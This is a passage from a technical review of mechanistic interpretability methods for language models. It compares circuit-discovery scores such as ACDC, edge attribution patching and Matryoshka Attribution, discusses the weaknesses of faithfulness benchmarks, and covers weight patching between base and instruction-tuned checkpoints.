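ACDC can find a backup that a score from the intact model would miss, because earlier removals stay in place. In the earlier example M = q + b − qb, either q or b is enough. Removing q first leaves M at 1, so ACDC removes it. Removing b as well would take M from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If ACDC tested b first, it would keep q instead, so the circuit depends on the order. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

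Removing one part at a time can also leave useless parts in the circuit. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the example of a circuit with one useful unit and two identical ones, combined by exclusive or so that the identical units cancel. Removing either identical unit alone breaks the output, so the search keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. They propose more thorough searches. They also use software that proves properties of neural networks to check a circuit over whole ranges of inputs and replacement values, and they tested this method on image networks.

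Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods from other fields. Subnetwork probing (SP) gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets where its activation falls between the corrupted and the clean value. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to keep the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes them towards 0. At the end, SP rounds each number to 0 or 1.

The other method, the Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), is the gate score that Michel and colleagues used to prune attention heads. Conmy and colleagues replaced its zero baseline with the corrupted activation and its loss with the metric, and extended it to queries, keys, values and MLP outputs. With these changes, HISP is the absolute value of the attribution patching score, rescaled within each layer, so the comparison included an attribution score.

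The table gives each method's ROC-AUC for separating the known circuit's edges from the rest, where guessing scores about 0.5. The methods used KL divergence on the three language tasks and the distance between outputs on the two compiled tasks.

| Task | ACDC, corrupted | SP, corrupted | HISP, corrupted | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
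| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Proportion of x's | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| List reversal | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

When activations were replaced with corrupted ones, ACDC ranked first and HISP last on all three language tasks. When they were replaced with zeros, ACDC and SP did worse on those tasks and much better on the compiled ones. The compiled results reflect the choice of reference circuit more than the quality of the methods, since Miller and colleagues later found that the "correct" circuit was correct only under zero ablation.

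HISP's results are the same, or nearly the same, under both baselines. This is odd because its scores depend on the baseline, and it makes these columns poor evidence about which baseline suits HISP. The KL divergence is also a bad choice for a first-order score, since its gradient is zero on the clean input. Switching to each task's own metric changed the order of the methods. HISP then had the best result on indirect object identification (0.836, against 0.707 for SP and 0.589 for ACDC), while on greater-than SP had the best result (0.812) and ACDC fell to 0.461.

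Sometimes a method's result differs from the known circuit because the known circuit is flawed. On the docstring task, ACDC left out two heads that the human researchers had listed, but those heads turned out to be irrelevant to the prompts. It also included a head that the researchers later added to improve their circuit.

On indirect object identification, one ACDC run found nine heads, all among the 26 in the hand-made circuit, but missed the Negative Name Mover Heads. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found the negative heads, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not described. The ROC-AUC counts the edges of these undescribed heads as errors, even if they matter to the model.

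Conmy and colleagues also ran a test that needs no known circuit. They applied the methods to a small model that copies repeated text, then again after resetting the network so that it lost this ability. A method that responds to the real mechanism should do much worse on the reset network. All the methods did, but HISP and SP with zero activations still improved their fit to the reset network, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

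### From ACDC to faster scores

Faster methods soon matched ACDC. Later in 2023, Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP) on the same three language tasks. EAP had the highest ROC-AUC on two, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third.

EAP beat ACDC, which measures each removal exactly, even though EAP's approximation was not very accurate. On the docstring task, where the model was small enough to patch every edge, EAP's scores were only weakly related to the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. Recovering a hand-made circuit requires only that its edges rank above the others, so a rough estimate may be enough. Exact measurement was still somewhat useful, since running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

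*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods, including EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two inputs, and Edge-SP, a form of subnetwork probing that learns a mask over edges. The researchers ran the methods on four language tasks, 30 times each, and cut every circuit to the size of the hand-made one. They then tested the circuits on new prompts, giving the excluded edges activations from other prompts, and counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For the greater-than task, they counted how often it gave a valid year.

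| Task | Size | Hand-made circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 963 edges | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 235 edges | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 24 edges | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 8 heads | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

EAP-IG did better than EAP on every task with edges, but no method was best throughout. Geng and colleagues also tested ten small networks from InterpBench, a set of models trained to contain a specified circuit. EAP-IG was best on all ten and scored at least 99.7% on each, while EAP scored as low as 25.8% on one. On the docstring task, three of the methods found circuits that agreed with the model more often than the hand-made circuit did, which is another reason not to treat hand-made circuits as the correct answer.

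The ranking of the methods can still change completely with the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits for a copying task in the Pythia language models. At equal circuit size, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy in the models above 160 million parameters, and EAP-IG's kept 2% to 15%. To explain the gap, the paper's
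 authors point to the disconnected edges that a ranking can leave. ACDC is less prone to this problem because it tests each edge with the earlier removals in place. Building EAP-IG's circuits backwards from the logits might therefore have narrowed the gap.

### A shared benchmark and what its score rewards

These studies used different prompts, circuit sizes and ablation rules, so their numbers are hard to compare. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to standardize these choices. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 combinations of a model and a task for the part of MIB that tests circuits. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, addition, subtraction, a simple multiple-choice task and two sets of school science questions. Researchers submit their results to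 a public leaderboard, which scores them on a secret test set.

MIB doesn't compare circuits with a hand-made answer. It takes a ranking, keeps the top k components or edges, and gives all the others their corrupted activations. With the logit difference as the metric M,

faithfulness of the top k = (M with the top k − M with none) / (M of the full model − M with none)

The benchmark computes this at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100%, joins the points with straight lines and takes the area under the curve. This area, called CPR, is larger for a ranking that recovers the logit difference with few parts.

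CPR can exceed 1, even though the full model's faithfulness is 1 by definition. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 and the fully corrupted one has −3. A circuit that leaves out the components that lower the logit difference might reach 12, giving it a faithfulness of (12 + 3) / 6 = 2.5. A high CPR can therefore mean that the circuit performs the task more strongly than the model does. Such a circuit is useful for finding the components that help, but it describes the full model poorly because the model's harmful components are also active.

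Arora and colleagues point out that the area also gives little weight to small circuits, which researchers care about most. It uses a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with up to a tenth of the components account for only about a tenth of the area, and the step from half of the components to all of them accounts for half. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from that step, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1.

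They therefore add a measure called compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit still gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. Exaggerating the logit difference does not raise a circuit's score on this measure.

### Learning a ranking directly

Instead of scoring each component by a fixed formula, Arora and colleagues train the scores so that the ranking does well at every circuit size. Their method, Matryoshka Attribution, starts with a score of zero for each of the N components and repeats these steps:

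1. Pick a pair of prompts and a random budget k between 1 and N − 1.
2. Turn each score s into a mask value between 0 and 1 with the formula mask = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid function. Choose the constant c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model on the clean input, and blend each component's output with its corrupted activation. A mask of 1 keeps the component's own output, and a mask of 0 replaces it.
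4. Compute the loss and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.1 and the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.1 and the masks are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask rises with the budget, so a larger circuit contains the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after Russian dolls. Subnetwork probing, by contrast, needs a separate training run for each circuit size.

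The method looks unlike attribution patching, but it begins as a form of it. When the researcher maximises the logit difference, each training step changes a component's score in proportion to

m(1 − m) · (e − ē)

Here m is the component's mask, and e is the component's own activation minus its corrupted activation, times the gradient of M. This makes e an attribution score with its sign reversed, computed while all the components are partly patched. The term ē is a weighted average of e over all components, and subtracting it lets a component rise in the ranking only if it helps more than average. The factor m(1 − m) is largest when m is 0.5, so components near the border between kept and removed change the most.

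Arora and colleagues prove that, after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal integrated gradients, again relative to the average, up to a small error that shrinks as N grows. Here, integrated gradients follows a path from the fully corrupted state (t = 0) to the clean one (t = 1) and weights each point by 6t(1 − t), whereas the usual form weights all points equally. Later steps differ from both methods because each gradient is then computed in a network whose leading components are already closer to their clean values.

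Patching all the components together can reveal importance that a gradient on the clean input misses. In M = q + b − qb, the gradient for q is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1. When q and b both equal t, the gradient is 1 − t, which averages ½ along the path, whether the points are weighted equally or by 6t(1 − t). The two backups, q and b, therefore each get ½ before the average is subtracted, while a component that isn't connected to M gets 0. The two halves add up to 1, which is how far M falls when both are removed. EAP-IG's blended inputs also shift all the components together, which may help explain why it finds more faithful circuits than EAP without estimating single patches more accurately.

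When the paper appeared in September 2026, Matryoshka Attribution led the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6 for edges, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The improvement ranged from 46% to 343% across combinations of model and task. For single components, training used about 500 prompt pairs, with one backward pass each. Training masks at many separate sizes took about 50 times as much compute and gave worse results.

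An average faithfulness of 5.6 means that the circuits raise the logit difference far above the full model's, so the method's lead partly reflects how well it leaves out harmful edges. Its lead on compactness is less clear, because integrated gradients matched or slightly beat it for some kinds of components, although they lost to a version of the method that samples small budgets more often. The method also has an advantage unrelated to how well it estimates patches, because it trains on the same kind of test that the benchmark uses. A gradient score predicts the effect of a patch, which is only an indirect way to find a good circuit.

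### Where the methods disagree

Arora and colleagues compared the component rankings of several methods to find out where the weaker ones went wrong. The methods largely agreed on the ranking of attention heads. Exact patching and the other methods with good results ranked the MLP blocks similarly to Matryoshka Attribution, but the gradient methods with poor results ranked them differently.

This matches the earlier comparison with exact patching, in which attribution patching did worst on MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. Misranking an MLP block also changes a circuit more than misranking a single attention head, because the block adds a large vector to the residual stream.

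Li and Subramani found the same sensitivity when they compared EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks. The two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same prompt. In the Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Depending on which method they used, a researcher could conclude that MLPs perform almost all of the computation or that attention heads perform a good part of it.

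### Pruning scores as circuit scores

In 2025, Hatefi and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation both to decide which parts of a language model to prune and to find which parts form a circuit. RelP takes its rules from this older method. In principle, one score can do both because what it measures depends on the examples used to compute it. Scores computed on general text identify the parts that the model needs overall, while scores computed on prompts from one task identify the parts that the task needs.

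None of the comparisons above ranks individual weights by weight times gradient and edges by attribution patching on the same benchmark. HISP comes closest, but it scores whole components, and Conmy and colleagues' version of it was attribution patching. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* scored the kernels of image networks in both ways but did not test edges in a language model. The mathematics predicts when the two rankings should agree, but neither it nor the results here can establish which would find better circuits when they differ.

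Such a test would have to account for the difference in units, because weights are much smaller units than edges and selecting the same percentage of each would favor weights. Summing the weight scores within each component would remove that advantage, but signed sums over the right weights equal the attribution scores computed against a zero baseline, so the test would then compare only baselines.

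### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

MIB and most recent studies use faithfulness to evaluate circuits, so their conclusions depend on whether a more faithful circuit is better. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same method for the same task. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. They call a pair misranked when the more faithful circuit agrees with the model less often on the new prompts.

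The table shows the percentage of misranked pairs on the four language tasks. The baseline applies only to the faithfulness score, because the test on new prompts always used activations from other prompts. The last column gives the average loss in agreement from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

| Method | Value from another prompt | Mean | Zero | Average loss, value from another prompt |
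|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Random guessing would misrank about half of the pairs, or fewer where there are ties. Faithfulness is clearly better than that with activations from other prompts, but not much better with zeros, or with the mean for EAP-IG. Some of the increase in misranked pairs is expected, because the zero and mean columns score circuits under one rule and test them under another, while the first column uses the same rule for both.

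The losses in the last column are small. A gap of one point is one prompt out of 100, so some of these pairs may be near-ties that another set of prompts would order differently. This may explain EAP-IG's high rate, since its circuits were often almost equally good. The result is a strong reason not to choose between two similar circuits based on a slight difference in faithfulness, but a weaker reason to doubt large differences.

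Faithfulness made larger errors on circuits that Geng and colleagues built without a search method, by swapping parts of the hand-made circuits for other parts. When ablation used activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 2,879 pairs of these circuits on the language tasks, and in 333 of those pairs the wrong choice lost at least five points. On greater-than with zero ablation, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

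Changing the metric doesn't solve the problem. For the circuits that the four methods found on the language tasks, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics (KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference) in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, or about 8%.

According to the paper, ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain, and one circuit may handle these unfamiliar inputs better without being closer to what the model normally does. To test this, the researchers chose 100 misranked pairs and restored the normal activations of some excluded edges in both circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of edges that made faithfulness rank the better circuit higher, and the same set also worked on new prompts. They tried up to 50 sets for each pair, and the largest restored 80% of the groups of edges. The result is more convincing for 60 pairs, where restoring about 5% of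 the groups was enough.

### Circuits that are not specific to a task

A circuit can be faithful without being specific to the task it was found for. Li and Subramani tested this by setting each task's circuit to zero and measuring accuracy on all six tasks. If a circuit is specific to its task, removing it should lower accuracy on that task more than removing another task's circuit does. They call the difference the specificity gap.

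| Parts in the circuit | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

With EAP-IG, removing the heads and MLP blocks chosen for one task did about as much damage as removing those chosen for another. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of the components that appeared in either. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of scoring method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

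In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appeared in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attended to the token that marks the start of the text. Such components may do general work that every task needs, in which case their high scores are correct, but it would be a mistake to describe them as the mechanism for addition or for finding an indirect object.

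Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions, so zero ablation doesn't explain the lack of specificity.

Individual neurons, by contrast, are specific to a task, but few of them recur from one prompt to the next, as the earlier consistency figures showed. Removing the neurons chosen for indirect object identification, the standard test case, did not change accuracy on that task. Li and Subramani tried sparse features in Gemma-2-2B as a possible compromise, but found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

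### Many circuits for one computation

Researchers who compare results with a hand-made circuit assume that there is one circuit to find. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption with a task designed to keep meaning from affecting the results. The input is five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five words again. The model must then repeat the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

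The model appears to copy rare and common words by much the same mechanism, although the circuits for them had different edges and the circuits for rare words were larger. Edges found only for one frequency band also helped on the others, and in the models above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Repeated runs within one band gave different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search.

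To check that their test could have found a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy from the prompt, or answer from memory. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same procedure detected the difference. On the copying task, the smallest advantage it could reliably detect for a circuit on its own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, so smaller differences may exist. They also treated each edge as a single unit at all token positions, so they could have missed differences between positions.

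The test method can hide these differences. Some studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, because it restored many edges that the search had rejected.

The study used ACDC, so it doesn't directly show how much circuits from attribution scores vary. But redundancy in the model affects any method that looks for a single circuit. In M = q + b − qb, a circuit with q and one with b are equally faithful. If the hand-made circuit contains only q, a method that returns b gets no credit, even though its circuit works. The ROC-AUC results from 2023 may therefore understate how well some methods do. For the same reason, finding that the circuits for two tasks share few edges isn't enough to show that the model solves the tasks differently.

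### Why researchers still rely on faithfulness

Despite these problems, researchers can measure faithfulness without already knowing the correct circuit. Syed and colleagues point out that automatic methods would be most useful for behaviours that nobody has explained yet, where there is no human explanation to test a method against. Conmy and colleagues likewise argued for measuring the KL divergence and the number of edges, because neither depends on earlier work being complete or correct.

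The proposed alternatives are mostly more ablation tests. Geng and colleagues compare circuits by replacing the activations outside each one and checking the model's answers. Li and Subramani remove one task's circuit and measure performance on another task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues test a circuit from one set of inputs on another. Circuits that pass on a single faithfulness score can fail these tests, but the tests still rely on the model behaving sensibly when some of its activations are replaced.

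Networks with built-in circuits provide a known answer to check against, though they may make the problem look easier than it is. Across the circuits the four methods found, faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 18.0% in the language models, with activations from other prompts as the baseline.

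## What changes when weights are compared with another checkpoint instead of zero?

A second checkpoint (a saved set of trained weights) can supply a baseline for a weight, which a corrupted prompt can't. Developers usually start from a base model, trained only to continue text, and train it further to follow instructions. Both models have the same architecture, so each weight in the tuned model can be compared with its counterpart in the base model instead of with zero.

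### Copying one component's weights

Sun and colleagues use such pairs to look for the weights that store an ability. Their method, weight patching, tests one component at a time:

1. Run the base model and the tuned model on the same prompt, and compute the metric M in each.
2. Copy the component's weights from the tuned model into the base model, and leave all other weights as they were.
3. Run this hybrid on the same prompt and measure how much of the gap in M has closed.

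restored share = (M of the hybrid − M of the base model) / (M of the tuned model − M of the base model)

They average this share over many prompts. For a neuron in a gated MLP, they copy the gate, up and down weights. For an attention head, they copy only the query and output weights. Several heads share key and value weights in the newer Llama models, so copying those would alter the other heads too.

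The ability they study is following an instruction such as "write in capital letters". A logit difference is a poor metric here because the model has to follow the instruction throughout a long answer, so they use a steering vector instead. They run the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference between the two residual streams at a fixed position, which gives one vector per layer. Adding one of these vectors to the base model's stream can make that model follow the instruction. They keep the vector from the layer where this works best, layer 17 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. M is the similarity between the stream at that layer and the vector. A high restored share therefore means the component's tuned weights bring back much of the internal state associated with the instruction.

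### The same formula with a new baseline

Exact weight patching needs a separate run for each component, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order version. If w is a weight in the base model and w′ is its value in the tuned model, then

predicted change in M = Σ (w′ − w) · ∂M/∂w

The sum runs over the component's weights, and the gradient is computed in the base model because that model receives the new weights. Dividing the sum by the gap in M gives the predicted share of the gap that is restored. If w′ is zero, each term becomes −w · ∂M/∂w, the negative of ordinary weight saliency.

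A weight that tuning left unchanged scores zero in this comparison, even if the model depends on it heavily. Unit C in the small network scored zero against the corrupted input for the same reason. A high weight-difference score means that the model depends on the change in a weight, whereas saliency measures its dependence on the whole weight.

The shorter step also reduces the overcounting that comes from adding the scores of a gated neuron's three sets of weights. Suppose the neuron's contribution is the product of three numbers, one from each set. If tuning raises each number by 10%, the product rises by 33%, and the three first-order scores add up to 30%. If all three numbers fall to zero, the product falls by 100%, but the scores add up to −300%.

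The same product can also score a whole layer. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it with the loss as the metric to check whether a layer's fine-tuning update helps or hurts on a given dataset. A negative value predicts that the update lowers the loss.

### Own change and inherited change

The match between summed weight scores and attribution scores breaks down when another checkpoint replaces zero. Let x be a unit's inputs in the base model, x′ its inputs in the tuned model, and s and s′ the weighted sums it computes from them. Writing Δw for w′ − w and Δx for x′ − x,

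s′ − s = Δw · x + w · Δx + Δw · Δx

The term Δw · x is the unit's own change, which comes from its new weights. The term w · Δx is its inherited change, which comes from the different inputs it now receives from earlier components. The last term, the joint change, is nonzero only if both the weights and the inputs change.

Weight patching copies a unit's incoming weights from the tuned model into the base model but keeps the base model's inputs to that unit, so the unit's activation changes only because of its own weights. Sun and colleagues' version of activation patching also keeps the prompt fixed, but it copies the component's activation from the tuned model, so the change includes all three terms. The first-order scores differ in the same way, because each multiplies the gradient by the change its kind of patching makes.

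The split also explains why the two scores agreed when the weights were compared with zero. If w′ is zero, then Δw = −w, so the joint change is −w · Δx, which exactly cancels the inherited change. They cancel because a unit whose incoming weights are all zero computes zero whatever it receives from earlier components.

For an example with inheritance, suppose unit A from the small network feeds another unit, D, through a weight of 2, and M is D's output. In the base model, A has its usual weights of (1, 1) and outputs 3 on the input (2, 1), so D outputs 6. Tuning raises A's first weight to 2 and D's weight to 3, so on the same input A outputs 5 and D outputs 15.

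| Unit | Change in M from copying its activation | Change in M from copying its weights | Change in M from setting its weights to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +4 | −6 |
| D | +9 | +3 | −6 |

Activation patching ranks D first, weight patching ranks A first, and deletion ranks them equally. D's change of 9 is the sum of 3 from D's own change (1 × 3), 4 from A's change (2 × 2) and 2 from the two changes combined (1 × 2).

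Given the same tokens, a component in the first layer receives the same input in both models unless tuning changed the token embeddings. The input to a component in the middle of the network reflects changes from every layer before it. Activation patching between two checkpoints can therefore rank later components higher even if tuning changed every layer by the same amount. This applies only up to the layer where Sun and colleagues read the residual stream, because components after that layer can't affect the metric.

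Friedman and Song (2026) also change weights and keep the prompt fixed in *Circuit-Diff*. They edit a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and compare the activations of sparse features before and after. Across 500 edits, 96% of the features in the edited model's graph were more active than before, but only 14% had increases larger than almost all the changes on prompts about unedited facts. Because the comparison uses activations, it can't separate features that the edit changed directly from those it changed indirectly.

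### Changes that work only together

In the example, the weight-patching effects add up to 7, but the gap in M is 9. The missing 2 is the joint change, which appears only when both weights have their tuned values. Copying in the opposite direction includes it. Putting D's base weight into the tuned model lowers M from 15 to 10, a change of 5 instead of 3. The average of the two directions is 4, which gives D half of the joint change. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this equal split for attention, where both the attention weights and the values they multiply can change between two runs.

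The joint change is large in some real models. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, split models at about 60% of their depth and combined base or tuned early layers with base or tuned late layers. The metric was the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's, at the first position where the two models preferred different tokens. The table shows how much this metric rises when tuned late layers replace base ones.

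| Tuned models | With the base model's early layers | With the tuned model's early layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | +0.76 | +2.44 |
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 |

On average, the late layers of the five instruction-tuned models have less than a third as much effect after the base model's early layers as after their own. A researcher who transplanted them into the base model would therefore badly underestimate their effect in the tuned model. The late layers of OpenMath2, which was trained on mathematics from the same base model as one of the five, work equally well after either set of early layers. A large effect in late layers does not by itself show that they depend on the earlier changes.

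Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical responses. One model in each pair received formatting instructions in ordinary language, and the other received them as made-up codes. The late layers depended more on the tuned early layers in the models given codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. One explanation is that the early layers must learn what a code means, whereas the base model can already process an ordinary instruction.

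These experiments give a reason to test a late component in both directions, by copying its tuned weights into the base model and its base weights into the tuned model. However, they swap whole blocks of layers, so they don't show how much weight patching underestimates a single head or neuron.

### Six instructions in the Llama models

Sun and colleagues compared the two kinds of patching on six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The tasks were to write in capital letters, avoid commas, include a title, divide the text into sections, put the answer in quotation marks and highlight parts of the text. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

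On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave its highest scores to attention heads in the middle layers and to nearby neurons, while weight patching tended to rank neurons in the early layers highest. Few of the top-ranked components appeared in both rankings, and the pattern was similar at all three model sizes. Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons carry the tuned ability in their weights, while the middle-layer heads collect and pass on the signal. Consistent with this, those heads attend much more to the instruction than they do in the base model.

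If the heads inherit their signal, the neurons that supply it should also rank high under weight patching. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads with the highest activation-patching scores. For each head, they found the 200 neurons whose weight changes would move the head's input furthest in the direction that raises M. For the best-matching head, an average of 54% to 57% of these neurons were also top-ranked by weight patching, depending on the model. Averaged over all 20 heads, the overlap was 34% to 37%. This is far above chance, since each model has at least 229,000 neurons. However, both selections use weight differences and gradients of the same metric, so some overlap would occur even if these heads played no special role.

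The contrast between heads and neurons comes partly from what the method copies. If tuning changed a head's behavior through its key or value weights, weight patching misses that change, while activation patching includes it in the head's output. Sun and colleagues also found that tuning changed MLP weights more than attention weights on average. Larger changes give larger scores if the gradients are similar, which may partly explain why the neurons rank high.

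### Removing the components and putting them back

Rankings alone can't show that the two sets of components have different roles. Sun and colleagues therefore ablated the top-ranked components in the tuned model, and separately copied the weights of the same components into the base model. On the capital-letters task, they first tested components before the layer where they read the steering vector:

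- Ablating a few of the heads favoured by activation patching sharply reduced the tuned model's accuracy, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little.
- Ablating the neurons favoured by weight patching did even more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behaviour.

After that layer, heads again restored little, while neurons were necessary and could restore much of the behaviour. To rank these later components, the researchers used the KL divergence from the tuned model's predictions, since nothing after the steering vector's layer can affect the steering-vector metric. The divergence has a useful gradient because it compares the base model with a different model, so it isn't already at its minimum of zero.

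The weak restoration from heads fits the idea that they pass on a signal from elsewhere. It doesn't show that their own weight changes are unimportant, because those changes may work only with tuned inputs, as in Zhou's instruction-tuned models. The test also favors neurons over heads, because the researchers restored up to 5% of each, and in Llama-3.2-3B, 5% of the neurons contain four times as many copied weights as 5% of the heads.

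Comparing the two rankings at the same number of components removes this advantage. When Sun and colleagues restored the top 5% of heads and neurons from each ranking, the components chosen by weight patching recovered more of the behaviour than those chosen by activation patching. This test still favours weight patching, because it restores components by copying their weights, and weight patching ranks components by the effect of doing that.

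The early neurons seem to work as a group. Ablating a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scoring them one at a time can therefore underestimate their importance, as it does with backup heads. The later neurons' effects were closer to additive.

Redundancy can also make activation patching and weight removal disagree, even without any inherited change. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers a network in which several components each carry enough of the difference between two inputs that patching any one component's activation changes the answer. Removing one component's contribution from the weights may leave the answer unchanged, because the others still support it. The paper proves that the two tests can disagree in this way and reports a trained network in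 which they do.

The top components also differed between instructions. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 early neurons that ranked highest for one task, performance usually recovered most on that task. Heads and neurons still had broadly similar roles across tasks.

### Seconds instead of days

The first-order version makes it practical to score every neuron. Sun and colleagues compared its top-ranked components with those from exact weight patching. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with run times on three consumer graphics cards.

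| Model | Components compared | Overlap | Exact weight patching | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Top 20 heads | 66.0% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Top 20 heads | 67.5% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | Top 20 heads | 66.0% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Top 1,000 neurons | 80.1% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Top 1,000 neurons | 53.3% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
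| Llama-2-13B | Top 1,000 neurons | 49.0% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

For heads, the overlap is about two thirds at every model size. For neurons, it falls from 80% in the smallest model to 49% in the largest. Part of this fall may occur because the test is stricter for larger models, since 1,000 neurons are 0.44% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-3B but only 0.18% in Llama-2-13B. Even 49% is far more than the 0.2% expected by chance.

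Exact patching of neurons takes so long that Sun and colleagues used it only for this comparison. The maps of important neurons therefore use the first-order score, and about half of the top 1,000 neurons in the largest model would be different under exact patching. The restoration tests are better evidence for the selected neurons as a group, because they copy the real weights and measure the model's behaviour.

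The ranking of weights can also be learned directly. Using a version of Matryoshka Attribution for weight differences, Arora and colleagues found that a learned mask linked a targeted behaviour to 1 to 2% of the weights and preserved other abilities better than a gradient score with the same budget.

Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge several tuned versions of Llama-2-13B into one model. For each head and neuron, the merged model takes more from the version whose weights score higher there. For three of four combinations of models, this gave the best average result across six benchmarks. When they merged a coding model with an instruction-following model, the average was 37.8, compared with 34.5 for the next best method. The comparison doesn't include merging by activation-patching scores, so it can't show that weight scores work better than those for merging.

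### What the method needs

Weight patching requires two models with the same architecture, one of which shows the ability much more strongly than the other. It finds what changed between the two models, not everything the ability depends on. If the base model could already write in capital letters and tuning only changed when it does so, the weights that produce the capitals could score near zero. The scores also depend on which base model the researcher chooses, just as attribution scores depend on the corrupted prompt.

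Tuning usually changes many abilities at once, so the metric has to isolate the one being studied. Steering vectors did this reliably for only six IFEval tasks and were too weak to use for the others. A component can also bring the internal state closer to the vector without making the base model follow the instruction, so behaviour has to be tested separately. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.1-8B, KL divergence selected mostly the same components as the steering vector, so the result there doesn't depend much on which of the two metrics is used.

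Dividing by the gap in M can also distort the average. If the tuned and base models differ by 0.5 on one prompt and by 0.01 on another, a change of 0.01 restores 2% of the gap on the first prompt and all of it on the second. A few prompts with small gaps can therefore dominate a component's average score, even though tuning changed M least on those prompts.

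## Can the components themselves be found in the weights?

Every score so far ranks parts defined by the architecture, such as heads, neurons, edges or single weights. A model's computations may not follow those divisions, because a neuron can take part in several unrelated computations and a single computation can run through several heads. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces and aims to find the parts as well as score them.

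### Saliency for a direction in parameter space

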